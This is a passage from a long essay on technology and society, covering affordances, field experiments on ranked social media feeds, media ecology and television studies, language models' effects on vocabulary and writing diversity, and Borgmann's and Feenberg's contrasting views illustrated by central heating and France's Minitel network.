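Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), where he focused more on what users notice. A flat plate on a door suggests pushing and a handle suggests pulling, so people struggle with a door that has a handle on the side they need to push. A door hidden in a panelled wall affords passage in Gibson's sense but is little use to a visitor who cannot see it. Norman later wrote of "perceived affordances" to distinguish his idea from Gibson's.

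The British sociologist Ian Hutchby applied the concept to the dispute over determinism in 2001. Some constructivists, including Steve Woolgar, had treated technologies as texts that different groups could read in different ways. Hutchby replied that an object does not support every reading. People may disagree about what a telephone is for, but it lets them talk at a distance and a bicycle does not. As a middle position between determinism and constructivism, he proposed that affordances frame what people can do with an object without determining what they will do. This position is hard to disagree with, partly because it does not specify how much affordances constrain people.

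The sociologist Jenny Davis tried to supply that in *How Artifacts Afford* (2020) with a scale of six verbs. The verbs are shorthand for the effects of features people have built.

| Davis's term | Effect on the user | Example on a social media platform |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Prompts an action that is easy to decline | A suggestion to follow an account |
| Demand | Requires an action before the user can continue | A password |
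| Encourage | Makes an action easy | A button that shares a post in one tap |
| Discourage | Makes an action harder | A warning before sharing an unread article |
| Refuse | Makes an action impossible | A limit on the length of a post |
| Allow | Leaves an action open without favouring it | A choice of background colours |

Davis added that the same feature can affect people differently, depending on whether they notice it and have the skill and the social or legal permission to use it. In her terms, the stairs in Winner's example refuse some people and allow others. The scale makes claims about affordances specific enough to be wrong, but placing a particular feature on it requires observation.

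### Experiments on ranked feeds

Social media feeds are a good place to test these theories because researchers can change the design for some users but not others. A ranked feed orders posts largely by a prediction of what will keep the user reading, clicking or replying. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows. In Davis's terms, ranking encourages reading some posts and discourages reading others. Users also have a hermeneutic relation with the feed when they read it to find out what is happening and what other people think.

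During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Each platform's sample had more than 20,000 people. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023) reported that users moved to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reported that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party).

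A related experiment cut the content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and again their attitudes did not change. David Lazer, who worked on both studies, told Fortune (2023) that the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do".

The ranked feed in the 2020 experiment was unusual, however, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election, many of them to reduce false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent in this period. Part of the apparent advantage of ranking over a chronological feed may therefore have been temporary. This weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes, since the estimate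 does not show that Facebook's normal ranking would have changed anyone's politics.

In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between the two kinds of feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 participants in the final sample, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and the rest had been using the other. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

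Switching the ranked feed off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study. Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is a small shift. For example, these people were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and affective polarization did not change.

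Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arose because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which remain in a user's chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. If this is right, the earlier experiments could not have shown that ranking was harmless, because they turned ranking off for people whose choice of accounts it had already shaped. Lazer's description would also be incomplete, since the feed helps form some of the inclinations it later serves.

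The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The direction of the effect is also specific to one platform at one time.

Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model to detect posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved such posts down for some users and added more for others. Most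 participants noticed nothing.

The researchers measured feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw less of this material were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, and the second group reported more, but these effects had gone by the final survey.

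Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the rise in American polarization. This gives a sense of scale, but it compares a survey answer given the day after the experiment with a trend that has lasted for decades. A platform also could not get a larger effect simply by repeating the treatment, because the extension had already removed 91 per cent of the hostile posts from view.

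A longer experiment helps show whether such effects build up. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some moved up posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees, but had no detectable effect on empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Months of treatment do not seem to have had a much larger effect than the week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, though the comparison is rough because the rankings differed.

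### From one user to a society

A small average effect can still matter if enough people experience it. If a new ranking moved one voter in 200 from one party to the other, the margin between the parties would change by one percentage point, more than the 2020 presidential margin in Georgia, Arizona or Wisconsin. An experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss a shift of that size. The example assumes the voters all move in the same direction. If a feed pushed equal numbers each way, the effects on the vote would cancel out, although the two camps might end up further apart.

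Multiplying the average effect by the number of users also leaves out their influence on one another. Let Y(a, b) be a person's average attitude when their own feed has setting a and everyone else's has setting b, with 0 for the old ranking and 1 for the new one. An experiment on a small part of the population measures roughly Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). The effect of changing the whole platform is:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

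The second bracket is the further effect of changing everyone else's feed on someone whose feed has already changed. The experiments provide almost no evidence about this effect. Iyer notes that in the 2020 study, people with chronological feeds still read posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. The experiment could not detect whether those friends would have posted differently after months without ranking.

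The further effect could work through people's beliefs about one another. Someone whose feed overrepresents angry posts may conclude that most people are angry and that such posts are normal. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* tests this idea with a field experiment on Bluesky, where an alternative ranking gave users a more accurate picture of social norms. Beliefs about norms could change what a person says in public without changing their own opinions, so a survey of attitudes might miss the effect.

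Publishers and politicians are even harder to study this way, because they respond to the audience as a whole. A newspaper will not rewrite its headlines because a few thousand readers have joined an experiment. Both groups in the experiment therefore choose from posts written for a platform where ranking already determines who gets an audience. An experiment could find no difference between the groups even if ranking had transformed political speech for everyone.

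Publishers on X have a reason to respond. Gauthier and colleagues found that its ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. There is some direct evidence that politicians have adapted to ranking. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook research into a 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team had told Facebook that the change led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. This is the party's own account, and it had a motive to blame Facebook, but experiments on individual users would not reveal this kind of response.

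Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopts them, partly because creators would have different incentives. They did not test this, and creators' responses could instead cancel some of the rankings' effect on individual users. For example, an activist whose hostile posts lost their audience could learn to write posts that the classifier does not recognise, or move to another platform. Researchers could learn more by changing the ranking for entire regions or countries and comparing what politicians and publishers post there, but they would need a platform's cooperation or a law requiring it.

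### Competition for attention

Ihde and Verbeek analyse how a person relates to a technology, and Gibson analyses how an animal relates to its surroundings. None of them set out to explain why a platform ranks posts as it does. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* gives the usual reason, that ranking for engagement is best for business, and suggests that companies may resist alternatives that threaten their income.

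In the 2020 experiment, people with a chronological feed spent some of the time they saved on other platforms. Iyer reports that they increased their use of TikTok by 36 per cent and of YouTube by 20 per cent. If Meta alone had abandoned ranking for everyone, it would probably have lost part of its audience to rivals that still ranked their feeds. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the pressure to rank is therefore largely structural. Bagchi and colleagues report that some Facebook employees say the company withdrew its emergency measures after the election for the sake of growth.

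Competition may constrain companies less than they assume. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings increased the time people spent on X by about 20 seconds a day and reduced it by similarly small amounts on Facebook and Reddit. A platform could probably adopt some of these designs without losing many users, so competition does not fully explain why it keeps its current ones.

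Users who depend on an audience also compete with one another. Verbeek advises us to notice how a technology shapes us and then use it deliberately. This suits the parents in his example, because a couple can ask for a scan just to learn the due date without giving any other couple an advantage. But an editor who deliberately ignores what the feed rewards may lose readers to a newspaper that pursues it.

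## Television and the study of media as environments

Verbeek's advice to notice how a technology shapes us assumes that people can notice it. Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English who became famous in the 1960s, thought people mostly could not. He was a leading figure in media ecology, which studies communication media as environments that shape perception and social life, whatever content they carry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wrote about a technology changing an environment, but media ecologists made a much broader claim.

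### Stone, paper and electric light

Media ecology owes a good deal to Harold Innis, an economic historian at the University of Toronto. He had studied Canada's fur and cod trades, and argued that reliance on a few raw materials shaped the country's settlement and politics. Around 1950, in *Empire and Communications* and *The Bias of Communication*, he extended this approach to the materials people wrote on. Stone and clay last for centuries but are hard to move, so he thought they favoured priests and rulers whose authority rested on tradition. Papyrus and paper are light, so they helped officials govern distant provinces. He thought a lasting empire needed a balance of durable and portable media.

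Historians can check an argument like this, for instance by asking whether an empire's administration shrank when papyrus became scarce. In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan kept the comparison with raw materials but made it psychological, describing radio and television as "fixed charges" on a community's psychic life, as cotton or oil is in a region that depends on it.

The book's most famous sentence is "the medium is the message". McLuhan used "message" to mean the change in scale, pace or pattern that a medium brings to human affairs. His main example was electric light, which has no content unless someone uses it to spell out a word. Whether people use it for brain surgery or for baseball at night, they no longer depend on daylight, and he thought this mattered more than any particular use. Railways similarly produced new kinds of cities, whatever freight they carried.

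The example is a good argument against looking only at content. But uses still matter, because a hospital that operates at night and a factory that adds a night shift change people's lives in different ways.

Some of McLuhan's other examples also depend on more than the medium. He thought print had made the French uniform enough for a revolution, but that common law and Parliament had kept print culture from fully taking hold in England. As with the stirrup, the same technology had different effects in different societies. He also described an Australian people among whom scarce stone axes had marked male status. When missionaries gave steel axes to the women and children, the men had to borrow them, and the men's standing collapsed. McLuhan blamed the technology, but the steel axes might have strengthened the old hierarchy if the missionaries had given them only to senior men.

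### Why nobody notices the water

McLuhan thought people fail to notice an environment because they have nothing to compare it with. In 1968 he remarked that fish know nothing of water because they have no "anti-environment" (Kuhns, *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*). He suggested that we could get some distance from a medium by visiting a society without it.

Wilbur Schramm, an American communication researcher, had already done this in *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (1961), which reported on research in ten communities in the United States and Canada. McLuhan acknowledged that some of the areas had no television, but he dismissed the results because Schramm had measured programme preferences, viewing time and vocabulary without studying the nature of the television image. He wrote that the same methods would have missed the effects of the printed book in 1500. That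 may be true, but he did not say what measurement would have shown that he was wrong.

Neil Postman, an American professor of education who introduced the term "media ecology" in 1968, explained the central idea more clearly. In *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change* (1998), he compared a new medium to a drop of red dye in a beaker of water. The dye colours all of the water. Printing, he argued, likewise changed all of Europe rather than just adding a printing press to it.

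Postman's main concern was television's effect on public debate. He said that American television executives, who only wanted to make money, had unintentionally turned political discourse into entertainment and reduced campaigns to 30-second commercials. This is close to structural risk, since the harm came from people pursuing ordinary commercial goals. He also thought that people come to treat a technology as part of nature. He expected the average American to find a proposal to ban commercials, or to limit television to the hours between 5 and 11 p.m., as ridiculous as asking the sun to rise later.

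### Raymond Williams and the institutions behind television

Other countries had done some of the things Postman thought Americans would find ridiculous. The BBC carried no commercials, and until 1957 British television shut down between six and seven in the evening so that parents could put children to bed. Britain also bans paid political advertising on television. The 30-second campaign commercial therefore came from the way Americans financed and regulated broadcasting, not just from television itself.

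The Welsh critic Raymond Williams (1974), in *Television*, had made this kind of objection to McLuhan. He argued that if the medium is the cause, everything else people ordinarily regard as history becomes its effect. That effect is the same whoever owns a station and whatever the owners want. McLuhan had treated instant transmission as a social fact, although existing authorities selected and controlled almost everything that was broadcast. Williams thought this made the theory politically convenient, since it discouraged people from questioning those authorities.

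*Claude Fischer and Raymond Williams*, a set of notes comparing two critics of determinism, says that Williams criticised both pure determinism and the opposite, "symptomatic" view, which treats television as a mere symptom of social change. He wanted to restore intention to the history of technology. People had developed television with purposes in mind, and those purposes shaped what it became.

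Mark Stahlman posted the passage from Williams to a mailing list and commented that Williams had misunderstood what kind of cause McLuhan meant. Aristotle distinguished a statue's efficient cause, the sculptor who makes it, from its formal cause, its shape. On Stahlman's reading, McLuhan was describing media as formal causes, patterns that give a society its character, so the objection that he ignored other efficient causes does not apply.

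This reply saves the theory by weakening it. A pattern can characterise a society without having produced it, so the theory no longer explains why the society changed. McLuhan also wrote that print "created individualism and nationalism in the sixteenth century", which sounds like an ordinary causal claim.

### A town that got television in 1973

In 1973 the psychologist Tannis MacBeth, who also published as Tannis MacBeth Williams, learned of a town in British Columbia with almost no television. According to McMillen's comic about her research, *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, the town had 658 people and mountains blocked the signal. The residents had petitioned for television, so they had not chosen to live without it. MacBeth's team called the town Notel, tested its residents before television arrived, and returned in 1975. For comparison, they also studied two similar towns. Unitel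 received only the Canadian public broadcaster, CBC, and Multitel also received American channels.

*The Effects of Media Violence on Children* (Ledingham, Ledingham and Richardson, 1993) summarises the results. After television arrived, Notel's residents spent less time sleeping, talking, reading, and taking part in sports and community activities. Researchers also watched 45 children in the towns' schoolyards, first in grades one and two and again two years later. Physical and verbal aggression rose in Notel but not in the other towns, among both the children who were initially more aggressive and those who were less so. A comparison of different children in the same grades two years apart gave almost identical results.

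Two findings do not fit the conclusion that television made the children aggressive. If it did, Notel's children should have started out less aggressive than those who already had television, but on the whole they did not. And in the other two towns, how much children watched in 1973 did not significantly predict their aggression in 1975. Notel's children began at about the same level of physical aggression as the others and then became more aggressive while the others did not, so they seem to have ended up more aggressive than children who had watched television all their lives. The novelty of television could explain this, but so could something else that happened in Notel, and a study with only one town like Notel cannot show which explanation is right.

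The results in Unitel and Multitel were similar, so the choice of channels made little difference. This would support McLuhan only if the channels differed in content, and MacBeth argued that CBC's programmes contained about as much violence as other networks'. If so, the comparison could not show whether content mattered.

### Test scores and turnout

*Go ahead, watch some TV*, in Maclean's, explains that television's expansion in the United States stopped for regulatory reasons between 1948 and 1952, so children in some cities grew up with it years before children elsewhere. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro used these differences to study test scores from the Coleman study, a 1965 national survey of pupils. Their preferred estimate was that each additional preschool year with television raised average adolescent test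 scores by 0.02 standard deviations. They could rule out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations per additional year.

Even at that limit, three years of exposure would have lowered scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is strong evidence against the fear that 1950s television badly damaged children's ability to learn. A research review reported in Education Week (1988) had already questioned whether television shortened attention spans, reduced creativity or lowered reading achievement.

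In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) used television's staggered arrival across American markets to estimate that it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. When television entered a market, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. The effect on turnout was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered extensively.

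Later work in two other countries gave different results. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) compared Norwegian municipalities that received a signal at different times, mostly because of geography. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) studied Canada, where until 1958 a district could receive public or private television but not both.

| Country | Television | Effect on turnout |
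|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly commercial | Fell |
| Norway | Public | Could rise |
| Canada | Public | Fell |
| Canada | Private | No fall |

The Canadian study is the best test of McLuhan's claim because it compares the same medium with different content. Turnout fell only where television was public. Politicians from districts with private television were more likely to speak up for their constituents in Parliament, and Bühler and Dickens attribute the difference to local information. The claim that content makes no difference to a medium's social effects therefore looks false for voting. Ownership alone does not explain the pattern, since public television had opposite effects in Norway and Canada.

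Postman's idea of ecological change fits the evidence better. In Gentzkow's account, television lowered turnout partly by drawing people away from newspapers and radio, so its effect depended on which media people already used. But Postman also said that a new medium changes everything, which is too broad to test. Notel lacked television in 1973, but its residents still voted for national politicians who campaigned on television elsewhere. If television had changed politics across the whole country, comparing towns would not reveal it, much as experiments on individual users do not show how publishers respond to ranked feeds. Comparing the country before and after television would not isolate the effect, because so much else changed in the same years.

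Some of Postman's specific claims are easier to check. He said television had made it impossible for an overweight person to run for high office, but Donald Trump, whose 2019 medical examination put him just inside the obese range, has won the presidency twice.

### Language models and the words people use

Many people now write and look for ideas with language models, but others still do not, so researchers can study this medium while they have a comparison group. Vocabulary is the easiest effect to measure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) brings together several estimates of how much professional writing has passed through a model:

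- At least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, based on more than 15 million abstracts.
- Up to 22 per cent of the content of computer science papers and 9 per cent in mathematics, based on 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024.
- Between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences.

Speech is better evidence of whether people's own language has changed, since these figures show only how often they use the tools. The same paper describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which the use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared the trend with an estimate of how it would have looked without ChatGPT, and attributed the rise to the model.

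*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a weaker effect in unscripted speech. People's word choices had moved towards those of language models, but only moderately and for some words, and the increase in "delve" was not significant. The study could not establish the cause because it had no comparison with a world without language models, which may have sped up changes already under way. Scripts may explain part of the difference between the two results, because someone who reads out a talk drafted with ChatGPT can say "delve" without having adopted the word.

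The evidence suggests that the models use these words so often because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than their architecture or the text they learned from. If so, the new vocabulary partly reflects the tastes of the people who rated the models' answers and the way companies used those ratings. This supports Raymond Williams, since a company could build the same kind of model and train it to write differently.

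### Similar texts and similar ideas

Changes in the range of ideas matter more than a fashion for particular words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies of how language models affect variety in writing. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people became more alike when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that models made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

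Results like these depend on how people use the model. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people wrote metaphors with different kinds of help. The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the others. Similarity was 0.036 higher with AI involved than when people wrote alone, on a measure where native English speakers averaged about 0.44. The increase came mainly when the model supplied the ideas. When people came up with the ideas themselves, groups with more varied language backgrounds still produced more varied metaphors.

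That increase is fairly small, and it comes from one task. Many other studies do not observe people working with a model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the research it reviews compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. One such study, of 2,200 college admissions essays, found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. This suggests what might happen if applicants had a model write the whole essay, but many will edit its draft or ask only for advice.

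Whether small effects accumulate depends partly on how companies design their systems. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which writers adapt to an assistant that may also learn from them. In a simple version, if each exchange moves every writer a tenth of the way towards one shared style, the difference between any two writers halves in about seven exchanges. In the paper's fuller model, design choices determine whether everyone converges or each writer settles into their own style, and personalising the assistant can preserve diversity. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and real writers also read books and talk to one another.

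Science may be a case in which competition would keep the process going. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while the range of topics scientists studied narrowed. Some of the individual gain may reflect the kind of scientist who adopts AI early. But if AI does help a career while narrowing the field, a scientist who avoids it to preserve diversity will lose out and hardly affect the range of topics. This fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. One scientist cannot change the incentive, but a funder could by reserving money for neglected topics.

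Media ecology has had little visible influence on this part of AI governance. *Questions to evaluate technologies* (2026), a post on a personal blog, turns Postman's five ideas into questions about AI, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article does not mention Innis, McLuhan or Postman. The article describes a different kind of environment, made up of rivals and rewards that people can often see. The Uber engineers, for example, knew they were under pressure to impress their new chief executive.

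A medium can also affect which options people think of, and they may not notice. If advisers to several governments asked the same language model for ways out of a crisis, they might all overlook the same option. Nobody has shown that this happens, but researchers could test it by giving teams a simulated crisis, letting some consult a shared model, and counting the different options they propose.

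## Central heating and the French Minitel network

McLuhan and Postman made sweeping claims about communication media. Substantivists, who hold one of the four positions in Andrew Feenberg's table, make similar claims about modern technology as a whole, which they think imposes a way of life on any society that adopts it. The American philosopher Albert Borgmann used central heating to show what a household loses when a machine takes over a task. Feenberg replied with the example of Minitel, a French computer network of the 1980s whose users found a use for it that its planners had barely considered.

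### The power plant on the Rhine

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but he thinks this description leaves out how the world comes to look to people who live with modern machines. His example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. A hydroelectric plant dams the river, uses the water pressure to turn turbines and sends the electricity through a network of cables. People then see the Rhine as a supplier of water power. Heidegger anticipates the objection that it is still a river in a landscape, and answers that it is one only as a sight for tour groups sent by the holiday industry.

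Heidegger used the term "standing-reserve" for anything people see as stock kept on call. An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve, and talk of "human resources" suggests that people are at risk of becoming it too. He called the outlook in which everything appears as standing-reserve "enframing". No engineer invented this outlook, and Heidegger feared that it would drive out every other way of seeing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of a forest, which a person might regard as sacred and not just as a source of wood.

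Heidegger wrote that this outlook was "never a fate that compels", so he was not a hard determinist. But he did sharply distinguish modern technology from everything before it. A windmill, he argued, turns with the wind but does not unlock the wind's energy to store it. Medieval millers, however, dammed streams to make ponds that stored energy until they had corn to grind, and a millpond differs from a reservoir largely in scale.

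The French sociologist Jacques Ellul reached a similarly bleak view through a different argument. His subject was "technique", which he defined as the totality of rational methods "having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, in a passage quoted in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*. The products of technique include machines, but also army supply systems, advertising campaigns and teaching methods. Ellul thought that once people know the most efficient way to do something, they find it very hard to justify any other way, partly because their competitors will use it. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference whose editor hoped to put technology under "the control of reason". Ellul sent an essay doubting that this was still possible. On his theory, any committee that took control of technology would itself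 look for the most efficient method.

### The stove and the furnace

Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, applied these ideas to heating a house. In Montana a century earlier, a family that wanted warmth had to fell trees, saw and split the logs, haul and stack the wood, and light a fire each morning. Some rooms stayed cold, and the stove could burn a child or set fire to the house. Central heating makes warmth "available", by which Borgmann meant instantaneous, present everywhere, safe and easy.

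The stove had also given the house a centre. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood, so each had a place in the household and a skill to learn. Borgmann called the stove a "thing", because nobody could separate it from the activities around it. He called a furnace a "device", because it supplies one commodity, warmth, and relieves the family of those activities. Engineers can replace its machinery completely, for instance by switching from coal to gas, and the family will hardly notice as long as the rooms stay warm. Borgmann thought devices were displacing things throughout modern life, a pattern he called the device paradigm.

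According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, Borgmann was concerned with "focal" things and practices, which need attention and skill and connect people with the world. He did not want people to get rid of their furnaces. He was also a more cautious substantivist than Heidegger or Ellul. He preferred to describe a pattern in how people deal with the world, and wrote that it was misleading to speak as if technology itself made promises.

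His best evidence comes from George Sturt, the last of a family of English wheelwrights. Sturt's men had chosen timber for its natural curves and fitted each wagon to a particular farm's soil and hills. After he brought in machines, he found the work less interesting to the workman, "although far more sure in its results". Wages rose, but he did not think the increase made up for the satisfaction his men had lost.

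### Nostalgia, essence and the empirical turn

An obvious objection is that this is nostalgia. The father who split wood in a Montana winter may have been glad to stop, and Borgmann admits that people often found such tasks a burden. The stove was also a fairly recent improvement. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that stoves reduced men's wood-cutting, while women kept cooking and prepared more elaborate meals. *Central Heating*, a short history, adds that some stoves already produced hot air, water or steam that could carry heat to other rooms. The stove was therefore already becoming a device itself, and a critic a generation earlier could have made the same complaint about it replacing the open hearth.

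Borgmann can accept much of this. A family may be right to give up a hard task and still lose something by it, and Sturt's account is harder to dismiss because he had done the work and employed others to do it. But Borgmann's categories are little help in choosing between devices. A gas boiler and an electric heat pump both deliver warmth from hidden machinery, so they fit the same pattern, even though only the boiler burns fossil fuel in the house.

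Heidegger's theory has this problem in an extreme form. In a 1949 lecture in Bremen, he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. The published essay keeps the remark about agriculture but omits the comparison. Farms and death camps may both treat living things as material, but a theory that groups them for that reason does not account for the difference between feeding people and murdering them.

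In the 1980s and 1990s, many philosophers of technology turned to studying particular machines and practices, a change they came to call the "empirical turn". Brey (2010), in *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, lists their complaints about the older generation: it was one-sidedly pessimistic, treated technology as unstoppable, and wrote about technology in general without looking closely at any particular one. As a result, they argued, it could not say how engineers might build anything better.

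The Dutch philosopher Achterhuis (2002), in *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, shows how thin the older evidence could be. Lewis Mumford had claimed that Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* was now a plain description of modern society. Achterhuis found that Mumford supported this claim almost entirely with other books and forecasts, and cited no research on how Americans were living with their new machines.

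Borgmann is harder to classify. In *American Philosophy of Technology*, Achterhuis includes him among six thinkers who made the empirical turn, along with Feenberg, Ihde and Winner, but elsewhere calls him the most faithful of them to the classical tradition. Achterhuis, a devoted runner, also doubts that running, one of Borgmann's favourite focal practices, would restore the solidarity associated with the stove, because it is solitary and fits easily into a technological society.

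Bosschaert and Blok, in *The 'Empirical' in the Empirical Turn*, object that supporters of the newer approach never made clear what they meant by empirical study. A close description of one thermostat, however accurate, could not confirm or refute a claim about what happens when devices replace skills in every part of life. To test such a claim, researchers would need to compare many technologies, or the same technology in different societies.

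### Feenberg's two levels

Feenberg agreed with the substantivists that technology carries values, but thought they had described only half of it. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) he distinguished two levels. In primary instrumentalization, people take something out of its surroundings and reduce it to its useful properties, as when loggers fell a tree and a sawmill cuts it into planks. In secondary instrumentalization, people fit the result back into a social world. To make a house from the planks, a builder has to follow building regulations, local taste and some idea of how a family lives.

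Enframing describes the primary level well. Feenberg argued that every technology also has a secondary level, which leaves room for choice. Central heating always turns fuel into warmth, but societies decide whether a landlord or a tenant controls the thermostat and how well builders must insulate the walls.

These choices are easy to overlook because they become part of what Feenberg, in *From Information to Communication*, calls a technical code. The code defines an object in purely technical terms that match the social meaning it has acquired. The small front wheel of the safety bicycle, for example, came to look like an engineering requirement. Steamboat boilers, another of his examples, exploded for decades while American owners resisted regulation, until Congress imposed stricter standards in 1852. After that, engineers considered the safety features part of a good boiler, and nobody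 regarded them as a sacrifice of efficiency.

Feenberg used "democratic rationalization" for changes from below, in which people who live with a technical system alter it to serve interests that its designers had ignored. Sociologists usually associate rationalization with managers who organise work from above. His cases included Minitel and the campaign by AIDS patients in the 1980s for access to experimental treatments, which changed how doctors ran clinical trials.

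### A network for information

In 1978 two French officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, reported to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing on how France should combine computers with telecommunications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, the country had fewer than 7 million telephone lines for 47 million people. Feenberg writes that Nora and Minc wanted a national information service to accustom the public to computers and give French manufacturers a protected market for terminals. The telephone administration also wanted new orders for its suppliers, who would lose business once most homes had a telephone.

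The administration began a large trial in Brittany in the spring of 1981 and launched the system nationally the next year. Technics History's *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020) notes that the system's official name was Télétel, but people soon called it Minitel after the terminal, a small screen and keyboard that plugged into the telephone line. Subscribers got the terminal free. Its official purpose was to replace the printed telephone directory, and officials expected other information services to follow.

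The OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) gives the following figures for October of each year. The hours are annual rates and leave out the electronic directory.

| Year | Terminals distributed | Services | Hours of use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 120,000 | – | – |
| 1985 | 1,887,000 | 1,889 | – |
| 1987 | 3,373,000 | 7,196 | 52 |
| 1989 | 5,062,000 | 12,377 | 70 |
| 1991 | 6,001,000 | 17,297 | 83 |
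| 1993 | 6,485,000 | 23,227 | 90 |
| 1997 | 6,150,000 | 25,201 | 83 |

Britain had introduced a similar system, Prestel, three years earlier. Its users had to buy an expensive decoder for their television sets, and at first outside companies could not connect their own computers. Prestel had only 76,000 subscribers after five years. The two systems used much the same technology, so the difference in uptake must come mostly from what Feenberg would call secondary instrumentalization, particularly Minitel's free terminals and openness to outside services. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that a technology produces the same way of life everywhere.

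### What the users did with it

Official documents on the project hardly mentioned messages between users. In an early trial at Vélizy, near Paris, engineers included a message system to collect participants' comments, but participants also used it to talk to one another. In 1982, Feenberg reports, hackers turned the technical support channel of Grétel, an information service, into a place to chat. Grétel's operators put up little resistance, made the feature permanent and earned a fortune from it.

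Other companies copied them, often offering sexual conversation between strangers under false names, which the French called "pink" messaging. In the summer of 1985, hundreds of thousands of people moving from one chat service to another overloaded the national data network, which crashed and cut off banks and government agencies. In 1986 students also used messaging to coordinate a national strike, through a service run by the newspaper *Libération* that quickly received 3,000 messages.

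Messaging's share of the traffic depends on what is counted. Feenberg puts it at 40 per cent of domestic hours in 1987. The OECD says chat services took 2 million hours a month that year, close to half of consumer use. In 1988 they made up 35 per cent of consumer use excluding the directory, but only 19 per cent of all use, because businesses and the directory accounted for so much of the rest. By 1992 these shares had fallen to 27 and 15 per cent. The directory remained the service that most people consulted, as the planners had intended.

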